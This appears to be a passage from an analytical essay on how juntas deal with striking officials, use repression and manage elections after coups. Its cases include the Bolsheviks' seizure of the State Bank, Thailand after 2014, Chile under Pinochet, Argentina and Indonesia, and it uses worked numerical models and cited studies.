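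The American journalist John Reed sympathised with the Bolsheviks, but his *Ten Days that Shook the World* records how badly they were doing. He writes that not one of the hundreds of employees at the labour ministry would show the new commissar where the minister's office was. At the welfare ministry all but forty officials struck, and orphans and disabled people soon besieged the building. The commissar, Alexandra Kollontai, arrested strikers until they gave up the keys to the safe, but the former minister had left with the money. Officials of the Credit Chancellery, which handled the state's foreign finances, destroyed their books.

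Serge, in *Year One of the Russian Revolution*, another sympathetic account, says that the central telegraph agency refused to send the Bolshevik government's dispatches and that shells and spare parts disappeared from army stores. Telephone operators also refused to transmit telegrams for General Krasnov, who was marching on Petrograd to overthrow the Bolsheviks.

### How the Bolsheviks got money out of the State Bank

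The Bolshevik government asked the State Bank for ten million roubles. Ivan Shipov, the bank's governor, replied that it could release money only on an order from the Treasury. He refused only the Bolsheviks and kept making other payments. On 17 November he said that the bank had paid out more than 600 million roubles in the previous week, including to the army and charities.

Obolenskii-Osinskii, who took part in the takeover and whom the Bolsheviks made the bank's manager, describes it in *How We Got Control of the State Bank* (1918). The finance commissar, Vyacheslav Menzhinsky, first marched to the bank with armed sailors and a band, though O'Donnell puts Trotsky at the head of the procession. The guards and minor employees had supported the Bolsheviks until then, but they feared looting and protested, so the sailors withdrew.

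The Bolsheviks then tried a decree, suggested by some senior officials, that ordered the bank to pay from the Treasury's account without waiting for the Treasury's approval. When Menzhinsky brought it to the bank on 24 or 25 November, two officials who had recommended the plan the day before refused to carry it out, and he dismissed them both.

The next morning all but four or five of the officials were on strike. The accountants came in but couldn't carry on alone. The new managers had read books about banking, but none of them knew how this bank worked, or even how many vaults and keys it had. They borrowed bookkeepers from workers' organisations and hospital insurance boards. On the second day sailors fetched the men who held the keys to the main cash office, and the managers threatened these men with arrest until they handed over the keys.

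Lenin wanted the money rather than just the keys. The managers could now have taken it by force, but they feared that the accountants would walk out. They waited another three days, then placed the government's decree in the cash box, as if it were an ordinary payment order, and took out five million roubles. The accountants grumbled as they counted the notes, until two dozen soldiers lined up along the table. To calm them afterwards, the managers invited them to elect two cashiers to supervise how the government spent the money.

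The Bolsheviks had the capital's armed men on their side, but they still needed more than three weeks to get half of what they had asked for. They got the keys quickly by using threats, because only a few identifiable people held them. The accountants' knowledge of the ledgers was harder to obtain by force, so Obolenskii-Osinskii had to bargain with them, even though he could have arrested them.

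### How the strike ended, and what it cost

The strikers could hold out because banks, businesses and foreign companies contributed to a fund that paid them full wages and sometimes more, according to the *Appendix to Chapter VII* of Reed's book. Reed says the contributors stopped paying once they realised that the Bolsheviks were firmly in power, and the strike then broke.

O'Donnell agrees that the money ran out but gives other reasons too. In December the government created the Cheka, a political police force, expressly to suppress the strike. Its agents searched flats and arrested officials, and couriers told the Bolsheviks where their bosses lived. As the state took over banks and industry, strikers also had fewer places to look for other work. In the model, if this doubled what an official could lose, from 24 months' pay to 48, it would halve the risk needed to make him comply, from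 1 in 12 to 1 in 24.

Junior staff began returning to the Credit Chancellery after about a month. Petrograd's teachers stayed out until January 1918, and officials of the former finance ministry until mid-March. Senior officials had larger pensions to lose, so under the model they would return first if they expected the new government to last. Many clearly did not expect that. Their juniors could hope to be promoted into the empty posts.

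The officials' strike at first left the Bolsheviks severely short of skilled staff. In the memoir *New Director of the State Bank*, a man chatting with Menzhinsky mentions that he once studied finance at the University of London, and Menzhinsky immediately offers to make him the bank's director. Telegraph operators were easier to replace because the navy had trained its own, and the Bolsheviks brought them in from the Kronstadt base to run the telegraph office. They also recruited factory workers for the labour ministry, but most of the educated people they needed opposed them. Ambitious newcomers and returning strikers eventually filled the offices.

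O'Donnell argues that the strike backfired because it pushed the Bolsheviks to build their own institutions and gave the Cheka its first mission. Officials at a Moscow bank branch later wondered whether the new rulers would have replaced only the people at the top if there had been no strike. This is plausible for the banks. According to the Soviet history, Lenin wrote before the seizure of power that the state should take over the banks' accounting machinery rather than break it up. But he had also called for destroying the army, police and bureaucracy, so the ministries would probably have changed a great deal even without the strike.

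### Thailand after May 2014

On 22 May 2014 the Thai army under General Prayuth Chan-ocha overthrew the elected government that Yingluck Shinawatra had led. Officials did not hold a strike like the one in Petrograd. Most stayed in their posts, and the junta, the National Council for Peace and Order, concentrated on transferring the few it distrusted.

Business Standard's *Thai military junta transfers 24 more officers* reports that within a week Thailand's military junta had ordered eight provincial governors and 16 senior police officers into inactive posts, which typically carry rank and salary but little authority. Some governors changed provinces instead. Chiang Mai's governor was moved to Saraburi and Tak's governor replaced him, according to Chiang Mai Citylife's *Chiang Mai Governor Wichian Transferred to Saraburi, Tak Governor Replaces Him*.

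In June the junta removed more senior officials. The Nation's *Many top officials shown the door* (2014) lists the attorney-general, the former head of special investigations and the defence ministry's permanent secretary, its most senior official. The permanent secretary became an adviser at the ministry, and another general replaced him. The junta later created posts for several transferred officials that would end when they retired, according to Bangkok Post's *Regime kicks off second major purge*.

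Officers took control at the top, with Prayuth becoming prime minister by vote of an appointed assembly in which serving and retired officers held a majority. The junta also took care over legal form, so officials who wanted lawful orders could now have them. *7 observations about Thailand's new, junta-picked cabinet* (Saiyasombut, 2014) describes how the junta issued an interim constitution and the king endorsed the cabinet. Article 44 of that constitution allowed Prayuth to intervene in the administration as he saw fit. In April 2015 he used it to transfer six education officials, including the ministry's permanent secretary, to other posts (*Invoking Emergency Power, Prayuth Transfers 6 Education Officials*, Khaosod English, 2015).

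In the compliance model, a ruler keeps more leverage over an official by transferring him than by dismissing him. A dismissed official has already lost his 24 months' pay, while a transferred one still has a salary and pension to lose and no longer runs a department he could use to obstruct the ruler. The junta was harsher with local politicians. In one order covering 71 people, it moved 21 senior civil officials to their permanent secretaries' offices but suspended 42 local executives without pay, according to Bangkok Post's *PM uses S44 to transfer, suspend 71 officials*.

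The junta presented later transfers as a campaign against corruption and patronage. That may be partly true, but the first wave mostly affected people thought to be close to Yingluck's government. Some officials gained, including the forensic scientist Pornthip Rojanasunand, who got her old job back and thanked the junta, saying, "I am a bureaucrat. I am ready to work to my best ability" (Saiyasombut (2014), in *The Thai post-coup government*). By December the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014) was saying that political deadlock had almost paralysed the administration and forced the army to step in.

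All this is consistent with Weber's account, but it is weak evidence of what Thai officials thought. Officials who have just been reinstated have good reason to sound grateful, and newspaper lists of transfers don't show whether officials worked slowly. Officials could also draw on recent experience, since the state had kept employing them after the army's previous coup in 2006.

### When refusal matters

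Officials who refuse to work hurt new rulers most when their skills are hard to replace. An army has its own drivers, doctors and signallers, but few people who can run a central bank. Officials would lose some of this leverage if AI systems could do their work.

The most powerful strikes can also hurt people other than the new rulers. Russia's railway union considered stopping the trains in November 1917 but decided against it because the cities needed food. The welfare ministry's strike harmed orphans before it affected Lenin's government. Shipov avoided much of this harm by having the bank keep paying soldiers and soup kitchens while it refused the government. But staff have to be at work to refuse selectively, and armed men can find them there.

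Numbers protect strikers only while they can afford to stay out. A strike fund lets them stay out longer, but its donors also consider who will win. They are likely to stop paying once the new rulers look secure, which is when strikers run the greatest risk. Strikers who can win within days are therefore much better placed than those who must hold out for months.

A rival authority gives officials someone else to obey and a reason to expect protection later. After the Provisional Government fell in Petrograd, many opponents of the Bolsheviks looked to the Constituent Assembly, an elected body due to write a constitution. The former welfare minister would surrender her ministry's money only on the Assembly's order. The Bolsheviks dispersed the Assembly in January 1918 after a single sitting.

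Germany's officials were better placed to resist in March 1920, when soldiers seized Berlin in the Kapp putsch. The elected government had escaped and still claimed their obedience, and workers joined a general strike. Bank officials refused to honour the new rulers' cheques without the proper signatures, much as Shipov had done. The putsch collapsed within a week.

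## Mass repression after a coup and its effects

Many new rulers begin by jailing or killing anyone who might call a general strike like the one that defeated the Kapp putsch. This removes the organisers and frightens everyone else. It can also give the officers who torture or kill prisoners a personal reason to defend the regime, since they can expect a trial if it falls, at least until someone else can credibly offer them an amnesty. Adolfo Scilingo, an Argentine naval officer who confessed in 1995 to throwing drugged prisoners out of aircraft, said that the navy had rotated its officers through these flights.

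### The dictator's dilemma

Frightened people praise the ruler in public whatever they think of him, so he finds it harder to learn who opposes him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book on dictatorship, and concluded that the more powerful a dictator is, the more reason he has to be afraid.

That conclusion doesn't always follow, because the police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models both effects. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a ruler is popular. People always cheer a popular ruler, but they may also cheer an unpopular one out of fear. The ruler and the opposition can see only whether people cheer. He can mobilise his security forces, which always saves him but makes power worth less to him. If he doesn't, the opposition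 challenges him whenever it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that he is unpopular, and it wins if he is unpopular.

The table shows what happens at three illustrative levels of repression.

| Repression | Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that a ruler they cheer is popular | Cost of mobilising | What happens if people cheer | Ruler's overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
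| Low | 20% | 77% | 0.8 | Nobody acts | 100% |
| Medium | 50% | 57% | 0.5 | Ruler gambles, opposition challenges | 70% |
| High | 90% | 43% | 0.1 | Ruler mobilises | 100% |

At the medium level of repression, mobilising would take away half the value of holding power, so when people cheer, the ruler prefers not to mobilise and to accept a 57% chance of keeping all of it. He loses power in the 30% of cases where he is unpopular and people cheer anyway. When people openly oppose him, he knows he must mobilise, and he survives. In this example, repression therefore makes him less secure only in the middle range.

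In the model, mobilised forces always win, but a new junta can't count on that. Gehlbach and colleagues open with Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Romanian dictator who addressed a crowd in Bucharest in December 1989, was visibly shocked when it jeered, and was dead within four days. He had misjudged the crowd, but his army also changed sides, which cannot happen in the model.

Rulers can try to measure discontent in other ways. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Martin Dimitrov argues in *Dictatorship and Information* that communist regimes used party reports, state security and journalism written for internal use. Such systems take years to build. Wintrobe (2001) argues that repression alone is not enough to keep a dictator in office, so rulers also need to give people reasons to support them.

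### Chile: from mass arrests to a secret police

Chile's junta took power on 11 September 1973 with the declared aim of destroying Marxism. In the first months, army and police units arrested, tortured and executed supporters of the overthrown president, Salvador Allende, including trade unionists and members of left-wing parties. According to Bautista, González and colleagues in *The Geography of Repression and Opposition to Autocracy*, official commissions later documented that, over the whole dictatorship, the state killed 2,123 people and forcibly disappeared another 1,093. It held 38,254 people as political prisoners and tortured 94% of them.

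Chile's junta had no specialised force for repression at first, so violence was worst where the army already had bases. In October 1973 a military death squad, the "Caravan of Death", travelled by helicopter to provincial towns and executed prisoners. It visited 16 counties, 15 of which had a base. Some provincial commanders resisted the mission, and it showed the rest what Pinochet expected of them.

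A new secret police, the National Intelligence Directorate (DINA), was operating by the end of 1973, and a decree made it official in June 1974. Its head, Colonel Manuel Contreras, reported directly to Pinochet. By then many of Allende's supporters were dead, in prison or abroad, and the remaining organisers had gone underground. Patrols and mass arrests were a poor way to find them. The DINA targeted one organisation at a time, using informers, secret prisons and torture. It concentrated first on the Revolutionary Left Movement, a small armed group, and by 1976 on the Communist Party's underground leaders.

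Disappearances allowed the government to deny that it held or had killed someone. In 1975 its agents passed off burned corpses as those of missing people and claimed that extremists had killed one another. But denial probably weakened the deterrent, because although a missing person's family and neighbours knew what had happened, people in a distant town with a censored newspaper might not.

In September 1976 DINA agents killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, with a car bomb in Washington. Under American pressure, Pinochet replaced the DINA in August 1977 with the National Information Centre (CNI).

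### Indonesia and Argentina

The killing in Indonesia was far larger in scale. On 1 October 1965 a group of soldiers abducted and killed six generals. General Suharto defeated the group within two days, and the army blamed the Indonesian Communist Party, which had about three million members. Over the next six months, soldiers and civilian militias killed suspected communists across the country. Most estimates of the dead range from 500,000 to one million. A government commission reported 78,500 at the time, a figure historians consider much too low. Suharto took emergency powers from President Sukarno in March 1966, after most of the killing, and ruled until 1998. The massacres therefore helped him take power as well as keep it.

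In Argentina the repression also began before the generals took over. Two guerrilla groups, the People's Revolutionary Army and the Montoneros, were already fighting the state, and the army controlled all internal security by 1975. After the coup of March 1976 the junta extended the campaign to anyone it suspected of subversion. In 1984 an official commission documented 8,960 disappearances, while human rights organisations put the total at 30,000. In 1978 a Chilean agent in Buenos Aires reported that Argentine army intelligence had counted 22,000 dead and missing since 1975.

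Published comparisons depend on which of these figures they use. Greitens writes in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that Argentina's military government killed 1,280 people a year and Brazil's killed 18. Her figure for Argentina comes to exactly 8,960 over seven years, so it seems to be based on the lowest of the three counts. Either of the other counts would make the contrast with Brazil greater.

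### Who joins a secret police

A junta also needs people willing to carry out repression. Scharpf and Gläßel's *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* examines recruitment to Argentina's Intelligence Battalion 601, which coordinated much of the surveillance, kidnapping and killing. Declassified American documents published by the National Security Archive trace the battalion's chain of command up to the army commander, Leopoldo Galtieri.

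Argentina's army forced out officers whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion, and cadets who finished near the bottom of their class rarely became generals. Scharpf and Gläßel argue that secret police work gave weak performers a way to rescue their careers, because officers with better prospects avoided it. They compared 152 officers who served in the secret police battalion with the rest of the 4,287 officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975.

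An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he had finished first in his class and a 9% chance if he had finished last (a 260% increase, not the "360% increase" stated in the paper). Members stayed in the army 16 months longer than officers with similar academic records from the same years. Within the battalion, the weakest graduates were more likely to start in the department that carried out kidnappings.

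Class rank is still a weak predictor of whether any one officer would join, since 91% of those at the bottom would not have. The general staff also decided who could transfer, so the figures may partly reflect superiors' preferences rather than officers' willingness. But they suggest that a junta can staff a secret police without finding many fanatics, because ordinary promotion rules give some officers enough reason to volunteer.

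### Why divided agencies kill more

Greitens argues that the number of people a regime kills depends heavily on how it organises its security forces. A ruler who mainly fears a coup divides them into rival agencies and recruits from a narrow social group. Agents then compete to impress him and have few ties to the people they police, so they have reason to use more violence. They also know less, because rival agencies don't share information and people outside their social group rarely confide in them.

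Poor information greatly increases the number of victims. Suppose the police want to catch 800 underground organisers in a city. They would have to arrest 1,600 people if half the names on their lists were correct, and 8,000 if only one in ten were.

A ruler who mainly fears a popular uprising builds a single security agency that recruits widely. In her dissertation, *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* (2013), Greitens finds that such rulers use less violence than others because their agencies know whom to watch. Taiwan's rulers killed thousands in their early years but far fewer after they brought the security agencies under one authority in the mid-1950s. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos divided his agencies, and killings rose. If she is right, guarding against a coup by officers also makes a new ruler more dangerous to civilians. Digital surveillance might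 give a junta better information without years of recruiting informers.

Chile fits the argument only partly. Greitens classes its security forces as divided until 1977 and unified under the CNI afterwards, and the later years were less violent. But the worst killing had ended by then, perhaps because the junta had fewer organised opponents left. Argentina doesn't fit well either. Scharpf and Gläßel describe Battalion 601 as a coordinating authority over the other agencies, which on this argument should have reduced the killing, but each service still ran its own secret prisons.

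Reviewers of Greitens's book raise broader doubts in Feaver, Brooks and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26*. Joseph Wright points out that nearly all the dictatorships Greitens studied ended in a peaceful move to democracy, while most other dictatorships did not. Risa Brooks adds that a ruler who has found another way to prevent coups will seem not to fear them. Egypt's Hosni Mubarak, for example, kept the army loyal for three decades by striking a bargain with it rather than dividing his security forces.

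### Measuring the effect on opponents

Rulers repress most where they already face the greatest threat, which makes the effects of repression hard to measure. Suppose 40% of people in one town and 10% in another oppose a junta, and repression reduces opposition by a quarter. The junta represses only the hostile town, where opposition falls to 30%. Someone comparing the towns afterwards would find three times as much opposition in the repressed one and might conclude that repression had backfired.

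Greitens points out that studies of crackdowns on protest miss cases where repression prevented protest from starting. Counts of coup attempts similarly leave out plots that the police stop early.

Bautista and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the location of Chile's military bases. Elected governments had built most of the bases long before the coup, mainly to defend the country. They compared 276 counties, looking only within provinces and adjusting for population, distance from the main cities and votes in 1970. Counties with bases had been no more left-wing before the coup than similar counties without them, but afterwards they suffered 2.1 more deaths and disappearances per 10,000 people, against an average of 2.3.

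In the 1988 plebiscite on whether Pinochet should stay in power, voter registration was 9.3 percentage points higher in counties with military bases, and the "No" vote was 2.2 points higher. About a third of Chileans lived in those counties, so this added about 0.75 points to the national "No" vote. "No" won with 55% and would have won without the increase.

The bases might have affected votes in other ways, but Bautista and colleagues found no difference in public investment, unemployment or migration. The result is still fairly fragile. If the bases' direct effect on voting were about a quarter of the measured difference, the estimated effect of repression would no longer be statistically significant.

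The difference between counties shrank after the return to democracy and had disappeared by the 2009 election. Bautista and colleagues think people near the bases had differed mainly in knowing more about the violence, and that the rest of the country caught up when the commissions published their reports. Voters may also have started judging the new governing parties on their record.

The vote took place by secret ballot, 15 years after the worst violence, with foreign observers present. It therefore shows what Chileans did once opposition had become fairly safe, but is weak evidence of whether fear kept the junta in power until then. Rozenas and Zhukov, whom Bautista and colleagues cite, similarly found that Soviet repression in Ukraine increased opposition only when the risk of retaliation was low. Fear and anger can coexist for years, which also worsens the dictator's dilemma, as when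 Pinochet stood as the regime's only candidate and lost.

### When repression leads to armed resistance

Repression deters people only if they are safer when they stay out of politics. Suppose someone who stays at home faces no risk of being killed, while someone who joins the rebels faces a 10% risk. If the army starts killing people almost at random, those risks might rise to 12% and 15%. Joining the rebels then adds only three percentage points to the risk instead of ten, so some people may prefer to be armed. Badly informed security agencies are more likely to create this situation.

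Indiscriminate killing doesn't always lead to a revolt, though. Indonesia's killers often chose their victims on the basis of rumour and local grudges, but the Communist Party was almost entirely unarmed, and a large part of society joined the campaign against it. The army destroyed the party's last significant guerrilla base, in East Java, in 1968. In Chile, the Communist Party turned to armed struggle in 1980, and a group linked to it ambushed Pinochet's motorcade in 1986, killing five bodyguards, but the group never came close to defeating the army. Even in Argentina, where the guerrillas were armed before the coup, the army had largely destroyed them by the end of the 1970s.

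All three armies stayed united against the left, and their opponents had no secure territory where they could train and regroup. Resistance lasts longer without those conditions, as in Myanmar after 2021, where ethnic armies already held land near the borders.

Syria in 2011 shows how quickly ill-judged violence can turn a minor incident into an uprising, although its government had not just taken power by coup. According to Brooks, security forces in the town of Dara'a brutally mistreated several teenagers over fairly mild graffiti, which helped set off unexpected mass protests. Soldiers who refused to fire on the protesters began to desert, and some formed the first rebel units.

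## Whether juntas hand power back, and how they use elections and constitutions

Few juntas lose power to rebels. Many give up power through elections they organise, while others organise elections to stay in power.

### Elections after coups, before and after 1990

Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, found that 25% of the 167 successful coups between 1960 and 1990 led to a competitive election within five years, compared with 74% of the 43 between 1991 and 2004. They called an election competitive if several parties could run, including the opposition, and the leader's own office was at stake. The election did not have to be fair, but in about three quarters of the cases they could check from each period, the coup leader was out of power after the vote.

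*A coup for democracy* (Goemans 2014) attributes the change in juntas' behaviour since the Cold War to foreign aid. During the Cold War, Western governments often tolerated a coup by a friendly officer, and an unfriendly officer could turn to Moscow. Moscow's aid largely vanished with the Soviet Union, just as the European Union and later the United States began to insist on quick elections after a coup. Donors can do little in the few hours a coup takes, but they have months of influence afterwards, while the new rulers look for money to pay their troops. Niger relied on aid for about 80% of its operating budget when soldiers seized power in 1999. Their leader promised the European Union early elections and asked it for help.

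Suppose a coup leader values keeping power at 1, the policies of a freely elected government at 0.4, and being overthrown at 0. If he has a 60% chance of surviving without an election, staying is worth 0.6, which is more than 0.4, so he stays. If donors cut off aid and his chance falls to 30%, he is better off holding the election.

The same pressure can prevent a coup. Suppose a plot has a 50% chance of success, failure is worth 0, and the plotter's present position is worth 0.25. If he expects a 60% chance of keeping power after a successful coup, the plot is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and he goes ahead. If he expects to have to hold an election, it is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, and he stays loyal. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2013), the published version of the study, uses this argument to explain why coups became rarer after 1991.

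Countries that depended more on Western aid held elections sooner after a coup, but only once the Cold War had ended, which supports the aid explanation. This is a fairly good test because poor countries depended on aid in both periods, and donors changed their demands for reasons that had little to do with those countries. But domestic opposition movements also grew in the early 1990s and could also have led to earlier elections, and 43 coups is a small sample.

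### Do coups bring democracy?

A competitive election can still leave a dictatorship in place, so researchers have also asked whether coups lead to democracy. Thyne and Powell (2016), in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy*, argue that coups against dictators make democracy more likely. They reason that leaders who have just seized power need legitimacy and economic growth, which gives them a reason to democratise quickly, and that a ruler who survives a coup attempt learns that he has to reform.

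Their test used the Polity scale, which rates governments from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). According to Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015), they found that a dictatorship was more likely to rise from below 6 to 6 or above if it had experienced a coup attempt in the previous two years, and that the effect was larger in the harshest dictatorships.

This measure can only detect improvement, so a coup that turns a mild dictatorship with a score of 2 into a harsh one with a score of −7 looks the same as a coup that changes nothing. Andreas Beger's Predictive Heuristics article therefore compares scores just before and two years after all 227 successful coups in Powell and Thyne's data. Countries became more democratic after 18% of the coups, became less democratic after 40%, and stayed about the same after 41%. Some of these coups overthrew elected governments,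 so the country's score had little room to rise. In sub-Saharan Africa since 1990, more than a third of coups were followed by liberalisation.

Derpanopoulos, Frantz, Geddes and Wright studied only coups against dictatorships and recorded what replaced each one. Before 1990, 14% of successful coups led to democracy within two years. From 1990 to 2015 the figure was 40%, but half of the coups still produced a new dictatorship. Repression tended to rise after a coup that replaced one dictatorship with another.

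They then compared the years just after a coup with other years under the same regime. Successful coups clearly raised the chance of a new dictatorship. The link with democracy was too weak to distinguish from chance.

The political scientist Michael Miller objected that this comparison leaves out the most relevant cases. If a junta takes power and holds elections a year later, every year of its rule falls shortly after a coup, so it has no years without a recent coup for comparison. This excludes sixteen short-lived regimes since the end of the Cold War, eight of which gave way to democracy. When researchers compare each country with itself instead, recent coups are associated with democratisation.

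Wright and his co-authors had reported that result too, in an appendix. They reply that in four of the eight cases the army had itself overthrown a democracy, so the return to democracy can hardly be credited to a coup. The other four are Haiti after 1988, Guinea-Bissau after 2003, Niger after 2010 and Egypt after 2011. Much of the statistical dispute therefore depends on these four countries, and in each of them soldiers have since overthrown an elected government. The finding that coups often install new dictatorships doesn't depend on the choice of comparison.

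Some coups may be more likely than others to lead to democracy. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) find that popular mobilisation pushes change after a coup towards democracy. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, find that coups by top officers rarely open the way to democracy, while coups from lower in the ranks can. Mali's 2020 coup had both advantages, since colonels led it after months of protest, but the country has not held a presidential election since.

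### Coups since 2020

Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers took power in eight countries: Mali, Myanmar, Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. Chad is a debatable case because its president died of battlefield wounds rather than being overthrown, but the army then bypassed the constitutional succession to install his son, General Mahamat Déby.

Four of the eight held elections within five years, counting Myanmar's in 2025–26, in which the party that had won the previous election could not run because it had been dissolved. That 50% rate is well below the 74% that Goemans and Marinov found for 1991 to 2004. Among the other four, Sudan's army has been at war with its main paramilitary rival since 2023, and the rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have given themselves terms that delay any vote.

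The bigger change is that coup leaders have been winning these elections. They used to be out of power after about three elections in four, but in Chad, Gabon and Guinea the coup leader ran for president and won. If each had had the old one-in-four chance of staying in power, the chance of all three staying would have been about 1 in 64. Three cases are few, and they may not be independent because the rulers could watch one another, but this looks like a break with the 1990s.

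One likely reason is that coup leaders can again find money elsewhere. Oxford University Press (2016) concludes in a blog article that coup leaders backed by major powers are much better able to resist pressure for democracy. After Egypt's army overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered $12 billion in aid. General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who had led the coup, held an election in 2014 and won 97% of the vote.

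### Why officers can leave and personal rulers often can't

Outside pressure works better on some juntas than on others. Barbara Geddes argued in 1999 that most professional officers care more about keeping the army united than about governing. For example, one faction of a junta might want to rule while another wants to return to barracks. If both stay in government, the first gets a payoff of 10 and the second gets 6. If both leave, the payoffs are reversed. If they split, each gets 1, because the army may fight itself.

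Neither faction wants to act alone. If the second convincingly shows that it is leaving politics, the first gets a payoff of 6 by following and only 1 by staying. A determined minority can therefore take the whole army out of politics. An army can also stay in power for the same reason, if the faction that wants to rule commits itself first. Goemans and Marinov accept that juntas quarrel over whether to leave, but want to know which side wins. They expect aid to strengthen the officers who favour elections. In Turkey, General Cemal Gürsel wanted a quick return to civilian government after the 1960 coup, and his side won. In Egypt after 1952, General Muhammad Naguib lost a similar argument to Gamal Abdel Nasser, who stayed in power until he died in 1970.

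Unlike a junta's officers, a personal ruler's associates have no barracks to return to. They hold office through him and expect to lose it with him. Even a dissatisfied minister would rather have a small share of power than none, so quarrels inside a personal regime seldom lead it to give up power voluntarily.

A ruler who gives up power may face prison. Suppose he values staying in office at 10, a quiet retirement at 3 and prison at −20. If he stays, he has a 30% chance of being overthrown and imprisoned, so staying is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. If he leaves and the risk of prison is the same, leaving is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 20, or −3.9. He therefore stays, despite the risk of being overthrown.

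An amnesty changes his decision only if he believes it. In this example, it has to cut his risk of prison after leaving to below about 9%. A promise he thinks has an even chance of lasting is not enough.

### Amnesties and reserved powers

Some coup leaders secure immunity before they hold elections. After Niger's 2010 coup, General Salou Djibo first obtained it for himself and his fellow plotters, according to Goemans. He then held elections and handed over power in 2011.

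Amnesties face the same commitment problem that divides coup-makers, because civilians have good reason to grant one while the army is in power and less reason to respect it afterwards. In September 1983, weeks before an election, Argentina's junta passed an amnesty that covered its own members. The new Congress annulled it in December. Two years later, a court sentenced Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera, both members of the first junta, to life in prison. The army was too weak to resist these decisions because it had recently lost a war.

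Departing rulers therefore often ask for reserved powers, which an elected government can't override. These may include seats in parliament, control over promotions or a veto on constitutional change. These powers make an amnesty more believable because the army can block its repeal, but they also deny the government that voters elect full authority.

Even strong guarantees of immunity can be revoked. Turkey's generals wrote immunity for themselves into the 1982 constitution. Voters removed the clause in a 2010 referendum, and in 2014 a court sentenced Kenan Evren, the leader of the 1980 coup, to life in prison at the age of 96. The guarantee had protected Evren into his nineties, but a 40-year-old colonel could outlive a similar one by decades and might reasonably decide to stay in office.

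### What a ruler gains from a vote

Sharan Grewal and Yasser Kureshi argue that coup leaders use elections to justify the coup. They most need to do this after removing an elected president, because they can't claim to have freed the country from a dictator. By promising a new vote, they can present the coup as a repair to democracy. Unlike in the aid explanation, the pressure comes from the coup's weak justification, and it can apply at home as much as abroad.

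Recent cases don't fit the argument well. Niger's junta removed an elected president and has held no election. Gabon's junta removed Ali Bongo, whose family had ruled for more than half a century, and held an election within 20 months.

A vote can also help a ruler stay in power, because he decides when it takes place, who may stand and what the ballot asks. In a constitutional referendum, for example, voters may have to choose between the junta's draft and indefinite military rule, so someone who dislikes both may still vote yes.

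A huge election majority can deter rivals even if nobody believes the figure, because producing it requires governors, police chiefs and polling officials across the country to obey the ruler. An ambitious general who sees them obey learns that they are not ready to desert. The result is much weaker evidence of what the population thinks, so the ruler still faces the dictator's dilemma.

Elections for parliament and local councils also create hundreds of salaried posts. The ruler can give these to allies who would be dangerous in command of troops, and at the next election he can drop any who disappoint him without having to arrest them.

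Finally, an election gives foreign governments a reason to resume normal relations. After a military coup against an elected government, American law restricts aid until a democratically elected government takes office. A government that wants to work with the new ruler anyway can accept the election as sufficient.

### Chile: a ruler removed by his own constitution

Pinochet's government put a new constitution to a plebiscite on 11 September 1980, the seventh anniversary of the coup. Officially, 67% voted yes. There was no electoral register, and blank ballots counted as yes votes.

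The constitution gave Pinochet an eight-year term from March 1981. Before it ended, the commanders of the armed services and the police would name a single candidate for the next eight years, and voters would accept or reject him. If they rejected the candidate, Pinochet would stay in office for one more year while the country held an open presidential election.

This bargain was attractive to Pinochet in 1980 because it gave him eight secure years in return for a vote he expected to win. The other commanders also gained, because it kept their veto over legislation and settled the succession in advance.

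The rules then became harder to manipulate. In 1985 the Constitutional Tribunal, most of whose members owed their posts to the regime, ruled that the coming plebiscite needed an independent electoral court. The government had to open a proper voter register, and opposition parties could send observers to polling stations. In the last month of the campaign, each side had 15 minutes of free television a night.

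The commanders nominated Pinochet in August 1988, and he lost the plebiscite on 5 October. The government was slow to publish results that night, but the opposition had its own count. Before the government admitted defeat, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told journalists that "No" had won. By several accounts, Pinochet then asked the other commanders for emergency powers, and they refused.

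They had good reason to refuse. To overturn the result, they would have had to break a constitution they had sworn to defend and probably order soldiers to fire on crowds. Accepting it was much less risky. Pinochet could remain army commander until 1998, and the new president could not dismiss the heads of the services. Nine of the first Senate's 47 members were appointees. A 1978 amnesty covered most crimes from the regime's first years, including the worst of the killing.

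Chile's opposition negotiated some changes to the constitution in 1989, and Patricio Aylwin, who won that December's election, took office in March 1990. The military's legal protections slowly weakened after that. British police arrested Pinochet in London in 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge. Chilean judges began to treat disappearances as ongoing kidnappings, which put them outside the regime's amnesty. A constitutional reform abolished the appointed senate seats in 2005, by which time the army had little to gain from fighting for them.

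Pinochet obeyed the constitution after losing Chile's 1988 plebiscite because the other military commanders wanted him to. A ruler who had already subdued his fellow commanders could probably have ignored the result.

### Thailand: an appointed senate with a vote on the prime minister

Thailand's generals designed a constitution that made losing an election less dangerous for them. They put it to a referendum in August 2016, under a law by which critics faced up to ten years in prison for some kinds of campaigning. About 61% of voters approved it. On a second question, 58% agreed that the Senate should join the elected House of Representatives in choosing the prime minister for the first five years.

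The House had 500 elected members. The Senate had 250, all appointed through a process that the junta controlled, and six of its seats went to the heads of the armed forces, the police and the defence ministry. The two houses voted together to choose the prime minister, who needed more than half of the 750 votes, or at least 376. A candidate backed by every senator therefore needed only 126 House members, about a quarter of the House, while a candidate with no senators needed 376, about three quarters.

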